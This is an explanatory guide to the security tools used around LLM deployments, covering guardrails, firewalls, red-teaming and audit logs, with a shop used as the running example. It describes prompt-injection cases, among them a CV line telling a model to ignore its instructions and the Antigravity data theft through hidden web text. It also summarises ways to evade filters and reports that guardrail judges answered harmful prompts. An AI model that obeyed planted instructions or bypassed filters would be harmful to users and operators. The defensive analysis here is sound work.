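# Guardrails, firewalls, red-teaming and audit tools for LLM deployments: what each does and how to choose

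## What guardrails, firewalls, red-teaming and audit tools are

Guardrails, firewalls, red-teaming and audit tools are four kinds of security measures for products built on large language models (LLMs). A guardrail classifies text entering or leaving the model, then blocks, edits or flags it. A firewall, which many vendors call a gateway, sits between users, models and tools and applies rules to every request that passes through it. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find out which attacks succeed. An audit tool records, protects and presents evidence of how a system behaved and how its owners governed it.

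Organisations usually run an LLM as part of a deployment, which also includes the model's instructions, data sources, tools, users and surrounding software. An online shop, for example, might have three deployments: a public support chatbot that answers website visitors' questions, an internal document assistant that searches the company's files for employees, and an operations agent that reads customers' tickets and email, updates records and issues refunds. An agent is an LLM that acts on other systems through tools. All three deployments might use the same model, but they can fail in very different ways.

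### One request, from user to log

Suppose an employee writes to the operations agent: "We billed Ms Lee twice. Please put it right." The message goes first to the application, the ordinary software around the model. The harness is the part of the application that runs an agent, carries out its tool calls and usually writes its log.

The application places the message after a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions in plain language. An example from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) begins "You are a helpful financial assistant". In the next step, called retrieval, the application searches the shop's records for relevant passages, here the refund policy and Ms Lee's ticket, and copies them into the same prompt.

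The model then generates text, which may include a tool call, a structured request for the harness to run a function such as looking up Ms Lee's payments. The model runs nothing itself, so the harness passes the call to a tool server, the program that holds the connection to the payment system, and adds the result to the prompt as more text. The model then generates again, and this may repeat for several rounds before it produces a reply for the employee.

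Many deployments connect the harness to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* (Park, 2026) describes its three participants: a host, which is the application the user deals with; a client inside the host for each connection; and a server, which offers tools, data and reusable prompts. Since the July 2026 version, a request to a remote server must carry the tool's name in a header, outside the message body, so a gateway can permit or refuse a call by reading only the header (Model Context Protocol, 2026, release post). The arguments, such as the amount of a refund, still travel in the body.

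The last step is logging, which the protocol does not provide. The same version deprecates MCP's own logging feature, and Park advises operators to rely on ordinary application logs and traces. Unless someone sets up such a log, there may be no record of Ms Lee's refund.

### Why a model can take data for an instruction

The model receives the system prompt, the employee's message, the refund policy and the ticket as one sequence of tokens, the fragments in which it processes text. Developers can label the parts, and training can make a model favour some parts over others, but neither measure enforces a boundary between them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that "there is only ever 'next token'".

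NIST traces many LLM vulnerabilities to this lack of separate channels, and compares it to the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C agrees the two are similar but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because SQL injection has a fix. Programmers can send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. LLMs have no such fix, and there may never be one. David C therefore advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

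Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its developer's intent. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, email or tool result. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has manipulated the system without having direct access to it.

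A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce output its safety rules forbid. For example, the shop's chatbot might have a rule against insulting people, but still write insults when a visitor asks for a comic sketch in which a foul-tempered pirate describes the visitor's brother.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. NIST classifies jailbreaking as a direct prompting attack, where the attacker is the system's main user. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) says a jailbreak can be either a kind of prompt injection or its goal. For defending a deployment, it is more useful to ask who the victim is. The recruiter received a false score despite doing nothing wrong, while the visitor with the pirate got what he asked for.

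The harm also depends on what the model can reach. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a string that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. A line hidden in Ms Lee's ticket could lead the operations agent to use the employee's authority for someone else's refund. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program with privileges that acts for someone who lacks them. David C recommends planning as though the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

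It is less clear how often this happens. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first among LLM risks in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that this was its third year running at the top, despite relatively few recorded incidents. Practitioners contribute to the ranking, so it is better evidence of what they fear than of how much damage attackers have done.

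### Where each tool sits on the path

Guardrails check the user messages, retrieved documents and tool results that enter a model, and the replies that leave it. A typical one is Llama Guard 3, an open model trained to classify unsafe content. Radwan and Deschamps, in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, explain how the network company Cloudflare uses it to label each prompt safe or unsafe and name a category, such as hate or self-harm. The label is an estimate, and every such detector mislabels some safe text as unsafe and some unsafe text as safe. Classifying wording also doesn't establish whether the writer has the authority to make a request. For example, the wording of "Refund order 1182 to the new card" is harmless whether or not the writer is allowed to request the refund.

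A firewall acts at an enforcement point, where software checks an action against a rule and can stop it. Its rules might let support staff look up payments but not change them, or hold any refund above €100 until a manager approves it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang prefer fixed rules like these wherever someone can state the security requirement outside the model. In their example, the model may propose a database query, but a separate policy engine decides whether the query runs. A rule covers only what its author foresaw, so the €100 limit would still let through a €60 refund to the wrong person.

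Guardrails and firewalls change what happens at run time, whereas red-teaming tests the system without changing it. People or programs send attacks through the whole system, usually before launch and again after important changes, and count how many succeed. The result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts or attack goals that succeed under stated conditions. It applies only to the attacks and the version tested. Meta's *Llama Protections* lists the company's security evaluations separately from its guardrails and states that no single guardrail prevents all risks.

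Audit tools collect records from every point on the path. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang would log prompts and replies, the identity of each retrieved document, the arguments of each tool call, policy decisions, user approvals, detector results and the model's version. David C adds failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the early failures may reveal the attack. These records can't reverse an action such as a refund, and their value as evidence depends on what was recorded. Cloudflare's firewall, as Radwan and Deschamps describe it, logs the result of each analysis but not the text of the prompt. This protects users' privacy, but an investigator can't later use that log to check whether the classifier was right.

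Buyers tend to start with a problem rather than a particular tool. Four concerns are common. Data exposure means that confidential information reaches someone who should not have it. Agent autonomy is the risk that an agent takes actions nobody authorised. Adversarial robustness is how well a deployment withstands deliberate attempts to break it. Audit evidence is what lets an organisation show others what happened.

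| | Guardrails | Firewalls | Red-teaming | Audit tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question answered** | Does this text look harmful, confidential or manipulative? | Do the rules allow this request from this user to this tool? | Which attacks succeed, and how often? | What happened, and who approved it? |
| **When it acts** | As text enters or leaves the model | As a request crosses the enforcement point | Before launch and after changes | Records during use; reports afterwards |
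| **Output** | A label or score, then a block, edit or flag | Permission, refusal or a limit | An attack success rate and a list of working attacks | Logs and reports |
| **Data exposure** | Finds and masks recognisable personal data | Restricts who and what the data can reach | Tests whether an attacker can extract data | Shows what left, if the log covers it |
| **Agent autonomy** | Flags suspicious instructions | Restricts tools and demands approvals | Tests whether planted text can trigger actions | Links each action to a user and an approval |
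| **Adversarial robustness** | Catches some attacks; new wording may pass | Limits the damage when an attack works | Measures it | Preserves traces of attempts |
| **Audit evidence** | Supplies verdicts for the log | Supplies decisions for the log | Supplies dated test results | Keeps the records and protects them from tampering |
| **Cannot do alone** | Establish who has authority | Judge whether a permitted request is sensible | Block anything | Prevent or undo anything |

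Some rows have more research behind them than others. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with hostile inputs, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, and 4.7% with actions, such as the misuse of tools. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 3.9 to 1. A count of papers does not show whether a defence works, but it suggests that the shop will find less published work on controlling the refunds its operations agent issues than on controlling what its chatbot says.

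### Why product names do not settle function

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) calls Meta's tool of the same name a "guardrail system", which describes it better than "firewall" does. It examines content with a jailbreak detector, a second check that inspects an agent's written reasoning for signs of injection, and a scanner for insecure code. Developers can add their own scanners. A team that installed only LlamaFirewall would still have to decide which users may call which tools, and enforce that elsewhere.

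Cloudflare's products show the opposite overlap. In August 2025 the company added Llama Guard's content moderation to Firewall for AI, where customers could combine it with limits on traffic. It was already selling the same classifier as "Guardrails", part of its AI Gateway product. Guardrails inspected both prompts and replies, according to Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, whereas Radwan and Deschamps listed the handling of replies in Firewall for AI as future work. At that point, a customer who wanted to moderate a chatbot's replies needed Guardrails. Cloudflare now sells Firewall for AI as *AI Security for Apps*. Akamai also includes content moderation in a product it calls a firewall, and its *Firewall for AI* blocks toxic, misleading or offensive replies.

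Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) describes a system in which a classifier attaches its verdict to a request, and a firewall rule written by the customer then either blocks the request or only logs it. One product can therefore contain both a guardrail, which classifies the request, and a firewall, which acts on the result. Buyers still need to find out which text the classifier checks and which actions the rules can stop.

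In January 2026, seven employees of the security company NeuralTrust tried to clarify the terminology. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) proposes one enforcement point that coordinates the separate filters. The GAF is modeled on the web application firewall, which inspects web traffic for known attack patterns but doesn't detect manipulation in ordinary English. It would sit between users and the application, and would also intercept an agent's tool calls and treat the results as untrusted. It could block a request, redact part of a reply, redirect the user to a safe answer, or alert an operator.

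The proposal has five layers. The network layer limits the volume of traffic, the access layer checks identity and permissions, and the syntactic layer checks the format of messages and tool calls. Much of this is firewall work that a program can do with fixed rules. The semantic layer looks for attacks in a single message, and the context layer looks for attacks that build up over a conversation. These two layers are effectively guardrails. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues acknowledge that the context layer often needs another LLM to examine the history. That LLM, too, must process text written by the attacker.

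The proposal is less successful at separating product types. It defines an AI gateway as software between the application and the model's provider, and a generative application firewall as a layer between the user and the application. Yet it lists an AI gateway between the application and the provider as one way to install the new firewall. The proposal is more useful as a checklist of functions. For example, it recommends falling back on stricter rules or human review when detectors slow down or fail. Cloudflare made a different choice in 2025. Radwan and Deschamps report that if the analysis of a prompt took longer than two seconds, Firewall for AI went ahead with whichever checks had finished, so a prompt could reach the model without a moderation verdict.

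NeuralTrust has a commercial interest in the proposal. All of the paper's authors work for the company, although eight outside experts endorsed the proposal, and NeuralTrust's *The First Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* advertises the company's product as having the best detection accuracy in the industry. The paper contains no measurements to support this claim. It gives a formula for the delay a firewall adds, but no value for any actual system. NeuralTrust has not kept to the term itself, and its *The Agent Gateway built for security* now offers customers a gateway for calls to models, tools and other agents.

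## How to find a deployment's largest risk

Buyers can't rely on product names, so they have to start with the deployment. They can find most of what could go wrong by asking five questions: whose text reaches the model, what data the model can read, what it can change or send, whom a failure would harm, and what the organisation must later prove. The order helps because one answer changes how much the next one matters. For example, a tool that sends email is a bigger worry if strangers can write to the model.

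### Five questions, in order

The first step is to list everything that ends up in the prompt, including retrieved documents, tool results and whatever the application remembers from earlier sessions, and to note who can write text in each item, since this is often someone other than its owner. For example, any customer can write a ticket in a shop's ticket system. NTT Data Intellilink (2026), in *Why read the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 now?*, quotes a warning from OWASP that attackers can also plant text in other trusted channels, such as feedback forms. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) points out that an instruction that gets into stored memory or a searchable document collection affects every later session that reads from it.

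A model can read material that users never see, such as the system prompt, tool descriptions, retrieved policies and sometimes a password that a developer left there. OWASP, as quoted by Invicti, advises assuming that outsiders can discover all of it. Search permissions also matter, because if the document assistant searches through one account that can open every folder, every employee can in effect read every folder.

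OWASP's account of "excessive agency" gives a useful set of checks on what the model can change or send. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP attributes excessive agency mainly to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. The corresponding questions for each tool are what it can do that the task does not need, how far its credentials reach, and which actions go ahead without a person's approval. A refund tool that can also edit bank details has excessive functionality, even if nobody has ever misused it.

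It is easy to miss that an assistant can send data out without a tool for sending it. Suppose a planted instruction makes the document assistant end its reply with an image whose web address contains a customer's account number. If the employee's chat window loads images automatically, its request for the image sends the number to whoever runs that address.

The list of risks should also include spending. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told the security company ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. An attacker or an agent stuck in a loop can use up a budget this way.

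The next step is to consider harm, and it is important to include failures that involve no attacker. In a scenario from Invicti, a developer's assistant reports a critical flaw that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. Who suffers the harm affects how soon anyone notices. An employee who gets a useless answer will probably complain, but a customer may never find out that their file went to a stranger.

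The shop can consider proof last, but it must do so before an incident, because nobody can reconstruct a log that the system never kept. It should write down who might demand an explanation, such as a customer, an auditor or a regulator, and what each would need to see. It also has to work out which duties are its own. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, notes that the act governs products rather than the way an organisation deploys an agent. A supplier would therefore probably have to report a flaw in the software it sold to the shop, but the shop would still have to explain to Ms Lee what happened to her refund.

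### Why private data, untrusted text and an outward channel are dangerous together

The answers about text, data and actions also need to be considered together. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. With all three in place, an attacker can steal data by hiding instructions in the untrusted content that make the model collect private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

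The security company PromptArmor demonstrated the whole sequence in 2025 on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Willison's collection *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes the attack. A web page offering a guide for programmers hid instructions in type one pixel high. Google's model Gemini read the page, gathered credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by opening a malicious site in a browser. Reading web pages, handling the user's code and opening sites are all ordinary features of a programming tool, so a reviewer who checked each one separately might well have approved them all.

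Meta widened the idea in October 2025 with its Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for instance by a person who approves its actions. The main difference from Willison's trifecta is that the third property includes changing something as well as sending something out. If a ticket tricks the operations agent into paying a false refund, no data is stolen, so the trifecta doesn't cover the attack, but the Rule of Two does.

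Both rules are quick to apply, but they don't cover accidents because they concern only attackers. For example, an agent that reads only employees' messages and can see and change customers' records satisfies the Rule of Two, but it can still misread "refund the duplicate" and refund every order that day.

An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm when attacked. For example, an agent that reads public comments and posts replies from the shop's social media account has no private data, but a hostile comment could still get it to publish abuse under the shop's name. Neither rule measures the size of a loss, so an agent that can refund €20 gets the same result as one that can delete the customer database.

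Counting properties by session can also miss untrusted text carried over from earlier sessions. If an agent reads a hostile email on Monday and stores a summary in its memory, Tuesday's session contains untrusted text even if nobody outside the company has written to it that day. The inventory should therefore record who originally wrote the text.

### The three deployments compared

The table gives the inventory for each of the shop's deployments. The chatbot has no tools or private data. The document assistant searches incoming email as well as company files, and the operations agent can write to the live production systems.

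| | Support chatbot | Document assistant | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose text reaches the model** | Any website visitor | Employees, and anyone who emails the company | Employees, and customers through tickets and email |
| **What it can read** | Public help pages and its own system prompt | Contracts, staff files, correspondence | Customer records and payments |
| **What it can change or send** | Only its reply | Its reply, plus any web address the chat window loads | Refunds, records and email |
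| **Whom a failure harms** | Visitors who rely on a wrong answer; the shop's reputation | The people and firms the files describe | Customers and the shop's accounts |
| **What the shop must prove** | What the chatbot told a visitor | Who received which file | Who requested and approved each change |
| **Dominant problem** | Adversarial robustness | Data exposure | Agent autonomy |

Adversarial robustness comes first for the chatbot mostly because so little else can go wrong. Anyone on the internet can try to make it write something offensive, and a screenshot is enough to embarrass the shop. The damage stops there because the chatbot has no secrets to reveal and no power to act. Its most common failure may be confidently giving an ordinary visitor a wrong answer about the returns policy, which none of the four problems covers. The shop should also check what visitors type in, because a customer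 might paste in a card number. The deployment was supposed to have no private data, but the number may then remain in the log.

The document assistant has private data and receives untrusted text through incoming email, so it completes the trifecta if its chat window loads outside addresses, which gives it a way to send data out. Closing that channel would stop a planted email from making the assistant send a contract to a stranger. But an employee who asks an innocent question about pay could still receive a colleague's salary if the search ignores folder permissions. Data exposure is the main risk in both cases, though only the planted email involves an attack.

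The operations agent has all three of Meta's properties, and some of its mistakes are hard to reverse. Even if a filter recognised every hostile ticket, the agent could still misunderstand an honest one, so agent autonomy ranks above adversarial robustness here, although an attacker could also exploit the agent's powers. Audit evidence is a close second, because the shop needs to know who asked for a refund to correct a wrong one or settle a dispute about it.

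Audit evidence isn't the largest problem for any of the three. It could be for an owner who must justify individual decisions, such as a bank that uses a model to help assess loan applications.

These results hold only for the deployments as described. If the shop let the chatbot look up orders, one prompt would contain both visitors' text and customers' private data, and data exposure could replace adversarial robustness as the largest risk. The shop would need to repeat the inventory whenever it added a tool or data source.

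### What the OWASP ranking measures

Many teams instead start from a published list, most often OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For the latest, which OWASP (2026) released in August, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told ReversingLabs that automatic classifiers found 6,639 of them detailed enough to sort. The practitioners' vote carries three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to overrule the vote.

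| 2026 rank | Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text makes the model depart from the developer's intent | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches the wrong people | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | An outside model, dataset or component is faulty or malicious | 3 |
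| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the material a model learns from | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Usage or cost runs out of control | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | People or programs rely on a credible wrong answer | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract the system prompt or other hidden material | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index behind document search has flaws | 8 |
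| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 |

Excessive agency made one of the two largest climbs, from sixth to third. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, says in the announcement from OWASP (2026) that this is where expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Zenity backs the project and sells security for agents, but that agreement still gives the move better support than the vote alone would. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the placing. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting that agency could leave organisations less secure. That may be a fair point about systems designed to repair themselves, but it doesn't justify giving the shop's agent wider refund powers.

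Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the practitioners' vote but near the top in the incident record, a difference Invicti calls the widest gap in the list. Its final place, seventh, mostly reflects the vote. A team whose model gives advice to the public has reason to rank it higher.

### Does successful defence hide prompt injection?

Prompt injection shows the opposite pattern. It came first in the vote but twelfth in the incident record, according to RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026), so a ranking by incidents alone would have left it off the list. The published weights do not fully explain how it stayed on top. If OWASP had averaged the two ranks with these weights, prompt injection would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, and any risk ranked third by both measures would have beaten it. Perhaps OWASP combined scores instead of ranks, and prompt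 injection won the vote by a wide margin. Another reason, according to Invicti, is that the project's leaders believe the incident record understates the risk.

They argue that few successful prompt injection attacks are recorded in a public database because teams work so hard to prevent them. Invicti accepts this and concludes that low counts mean the defences are working. Practitioners may instead overrate the danger, because prompt injection is the best-known flaw peculiar to LLMs and some of the people and companies involved with the list earn their living from security. Constantin points out that Wilson, for example, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam.

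A low count of known incidents could mean that defences are working or that practitioners are overrating the danger. The number of attempted attacks and the number of exposed deployments would help distinguish the two, but a list of incidents includes neither. If defences are working, well-protected organisations should see many failed attempts, and poorly protected ones should suffer more successful attacks. If practitioners are overrating the danger, even attempts should be rare.

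Other evidence makes the defence explanation less convincing. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, better detection by models probably isn't keeping the count low, though limits on what a fooled model can access might be. Organisations also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet the incident record for that risk matches the vote. OWASP would need to explain why defence lowers the incident count for injections but not for leaks.

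But the claim that prompt injection is overrated also has problems. The Antigravity demonstration worked against a major company's product, and Wilson has become more pessimistic. He says the project no longer believes, as it did three years ago, that developers can largely avoid prompt injection if they take enough care.

The count may also be low because of how people record incidents. Suppose a planted email makes the document assistant leak a contract. The cause is prompt injection and the result is disclosure of sensitive information, so each risk's rank depends partly on which heading the classifier chooses. rharang's *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* describes a similar overlap in the previous edition, where the entry on vector and embedding weaknesses could have been split among prompt injection, excessive agency and supply chain. Automatic sorting adds its own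 errors. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that checked an LLM's classifications against those of human experts, but it covered only ten reports, too few to show how often the method errs across thousands.

The word "incident" can mean several things. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset by emmanuelgjr, counts disclosed vulnerabilities and researchers' demonstrations as well as real breaches, and includes an entry for each type of attack in a scanning tool. Its total therefore depends partly on what researchers choose to publish. OWASP's separate collection also draws on vulnerability databases, which mainly list flaws in products that many customers share. If someone tricked the shop's own agent into paying a false refund, the shop would have little reason to report it to those databases.

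So prompt injection may not be as rare as the incident record suggests, and the vote is only weak evidence that it does the most damage. A team can reasonably assume that injection is possible wherever a stranger's text reaches its model, and use the rest of the inventory to judge how much harm an injection would do.

### Why a general ranking cannot replace the inventory

OWASP's list combines experience from very different systems. For a chatbot that can only reply, excessive agency (ranked third) hardly applies, and misinformation (ranked seventh) may be the failure visitors meet most often. The list is intentionally incomplete for the operations agent. OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, and Invicti advises using both lists if a model acts through tools. OWASP has also taken over an Agent Control Standard for enforcing limits on agents while they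 run.

A rank does not give the size of a risk either. The gap between third and fourth place might be large or trivial, and a shop needs an expected-loss estimate to judge what a failure would cost it. The list works better as a check on a finished inventory of risks. Reading its ten entries might remind the shop that it never asked what happens when an agent gets stuck in a loop.

Working down the OWASP list in order can leave a serious gap open. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, the largest drop of any entry. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, said it fell because the risks above it became more urgent, not because output handling had become safe. In the same edition, OWASP extended the entry to cover chat windows that automatically load outside addresses. A team that followed the ranking would deal with this channel last, even though it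 would complete the lethal trifecta for the shop's document assistant.

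## Guardrails: screening what enters and leaves the model

Once a team knows whose text reaches its model, it often starts by buying a guardrail, because it can usually add one without changing the model or its tools. Guardrails use several methods to classify text, which differ in cost, the attacks they miss and how many harmless requests they block.

### How a guardrail classifies text

The guardrail that needs the least compute is a list of patterns. A rule can match any prompt in which "ignore" comes before "previous instructions", the best-known wording of a prompt injection. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) tested 30 such patterns on a programming tutor whose students want it to hand over finished solutions. The patterns alone stopped 112 of 369 synthetic attacks. Further checks, mainly on the format of inputs and outputs, raised the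 total to 198. Together, the patterns and checks took 2.5 milliseconds per query and blocked none of 111 harmless questions.

Pattern rules are fast and easy to explain, but an attacker can often get past them by rewording the request. Broader rules catch more attacks but also flag many more innocent requests. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of detectors for misbehaving agents, pattern rules flagged 86% of the bad runs and 78% of the good ones.

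A trained classifier learns from prompts labelled harmful or harmless. Developers adjust it until the harmful ones tend to get higher scores. The operator picks a threshold, and the guardrail acts on anything that scores above it. Simple classifiers only count words, while larger ones, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, also use word order and context. In Maiorano's test, Prompt Guard missed 38% of the attacks and blocked 3.6% of the harmless questions.

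An LLM judge is a language model that checks text against a written policy. The operator can change what it blocks by editing the policy, without retraining the model. Judges handle more kinds of wording than small classifiers but are slower. NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit that can call an LLM for its checks, blocked all of Maiorano's attacks, but it also blocked 16% of the harmless questions and took about 1.5 seconds.

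A judge can also answer a harmful prompt instead of labelling it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found this behaviour in two of the ten guardrail models tested. By an automated count, it occurred in 13.6% of one model's responses and 11.1% of the other's. Some of these answers were complete disinformation articles. An application should therefore accept only valid labels from a judge and never pass any other output from it to users.

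A probe works on the protected model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. This takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model over the internet can't build one and has to rely on whatever the provider runs.

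Cascades combine these methods. A check that needs little computation examines everything and sends suspicious cases to a better check that needs more. Many false alarms from the first check are acceptable, since each leads only to a second look, but an attack it misses never reaches the better check. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports that a cascade of rules, a classifier and LLM judges finished within 118 milliseconds for 95% of requests. The large models it was tested with took more than four seconds to answer, so users would hardly notice the extra delay.

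### Screening prompts, replies or both

Input screening can stop an attack before the model reads it. For the document assistant and the operations agent, it has to cover retrieved documents and tool results as well as users' messages, or it will miss planted instructions. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks, that input screening also saves the cost of generating a reply. But it has to predict from the prompt alone whether the reply will be harmful.

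Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested input screening with Jev, a model that returns a probability in answer to a question the developer writes, such as whether a prompt is harmful. Screening reduced the share of 720 prompts labelled harmful that a small open model answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but it raised refusals of 250 harmless prompts from 1.2% to 10.8%. The increase would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, because the harmless prompts came from a test set that deliberately uses alarming words, as in a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo.

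Output screening checks the model's reply. In a second version of the system, Jev blocked only prompts it scored at 0.9 or more and let those below 0.3 through. For prompts in between, the model wrote a reply and Jev checked it. This version answered the question "What is suicide?", which the input filter had blocked. The share of harmless prompts refused fell to 4.0%, while the model answered 5.6% of the harmful ones.

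Most of this change came from the looser rule for blocking prompts. The check on replies stopped 13 replies, but one of the researchers read them and found that six were safe. With the same input thresholds and no check on replies, the system would have answered 6.5% of the harmful prompts and refused only 1.6% of the harmless ones. The check may have done badly partly because it received each reply without the prompt.

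Attackers can exploit filters that check prompts and replies separately. Cunningham and colleagues describe a user who asks for a chemical recipe as a riddle and gets an answer in the same poetic terms, which looks harmless to a filter that checks only the reply. Other attackers scatter a forbidden question across a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it, so that no single piece of the prompt looks suspicious. The team responded with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and the reply together as the model writes the reply.

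Most chatbots show their replies word by word, which complicates output screening. The application can hold back the whole reply until the check finishes, which makes the user wait, or it can stop the reply partway, after the user has already read the beginning. The cut-off can also come late. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fault in the test system delayed the cut-off, so users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

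An operator must also decide what an alarm does. Blocking prevents harm, but a false alarm stops a legitimate request. Flagging lets the text through and records it for a person to review, which takes staff time and can only prevent later harm. Blocking usually makes sense for the shop's chatbot because a visitor can rephrase a blocked question. For the operations agent, a flag is of little use if someone reads it after the refund has gone out, so an alarm should hold the refund until an employee approves it.

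### Why most alarms can be false

Two rates describe a detector's accuracy. The true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of attacks it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags. The share of flagged inputs that are attacks depends on both rates and on how common attacks are.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. A filter with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate catches 900 attacks. It also raises 9,990 false alarms, 1% of the 999,000 legitimate prompts, so only about 8% of its 10,890 alarms are real. If an employee spends two minutes reviewing each flagged prompt, the reviews take 363 hours a day. If the filter blocks flagged prompts automatically, it rejects almost 10,000 legitimate ones a day.

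If *p* is the share of prompts that are attacks, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*). When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate matters most. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises the share of real alarms to 47%, provided detection stays at 90%.

| | 1% false positives, 90% detection | 0.1% false positives, 90% detection | 0.1% false positives, 50% detection |
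|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks caught** | 900 | 900 | 500 |
| **Attacks missed** | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| **False alarms** | 9,990 | 999 | 999 |
| **Share of alarms that are real** | 8% | 47% | 33% |

Raising the threshold usually lowers detection, whereas the last column holds it constant. Attacks and harmless prompts can get similar scores: a security trainer who asks how prompt injection works may get a high score, and a politely worded attack a low one. A threshold high enough to let the trainer through also lets through every attack that scored about the same. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), for example, a stricter threshold for flagging prompts, applied to a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, cut false positives from 4.0% to 0.8% but reduced detection by 6.3 percentage points.

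Some detectors hardly allow this trade. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a judge that reasons before giving its verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly zero or one, which left no room to adjust the threshold. When limited to a 1% false positive rate, the judge kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

A vendor's figure for the share of alarms that are real therefore means little without the attack rate in the test. *StepShield* calculates that 60% of its LLM judge's alarms were real in a test where 8.1% of agent runs were bad. The judge detected 95.4% of the bad runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. If only one run in a thousand were bad, the same detection and false positive rates would mean that less than 2% of its alarms were real.

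### How well detection holds up on unfamiliar prompts

Many published accuracy figures come from test prompts that resemble the training data. To measure how much this matters, Akinrele and Gowda of the University of Nottingham (*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, May 2026) trained several detectors on only 694 prompts, 504 of them attacks, from three public collections. They then measured detection at fixed false-positive rates on held-out prompts from the same collections and on three unfamiliar sets.

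The table shows results for DeBERTa, a small language model the researchers trained as a classifier, averaged over three versions of the training data. The last column shows results for the prompt injection scanner from LLM Guard, a ready-made security toolkit, which they used without further training.

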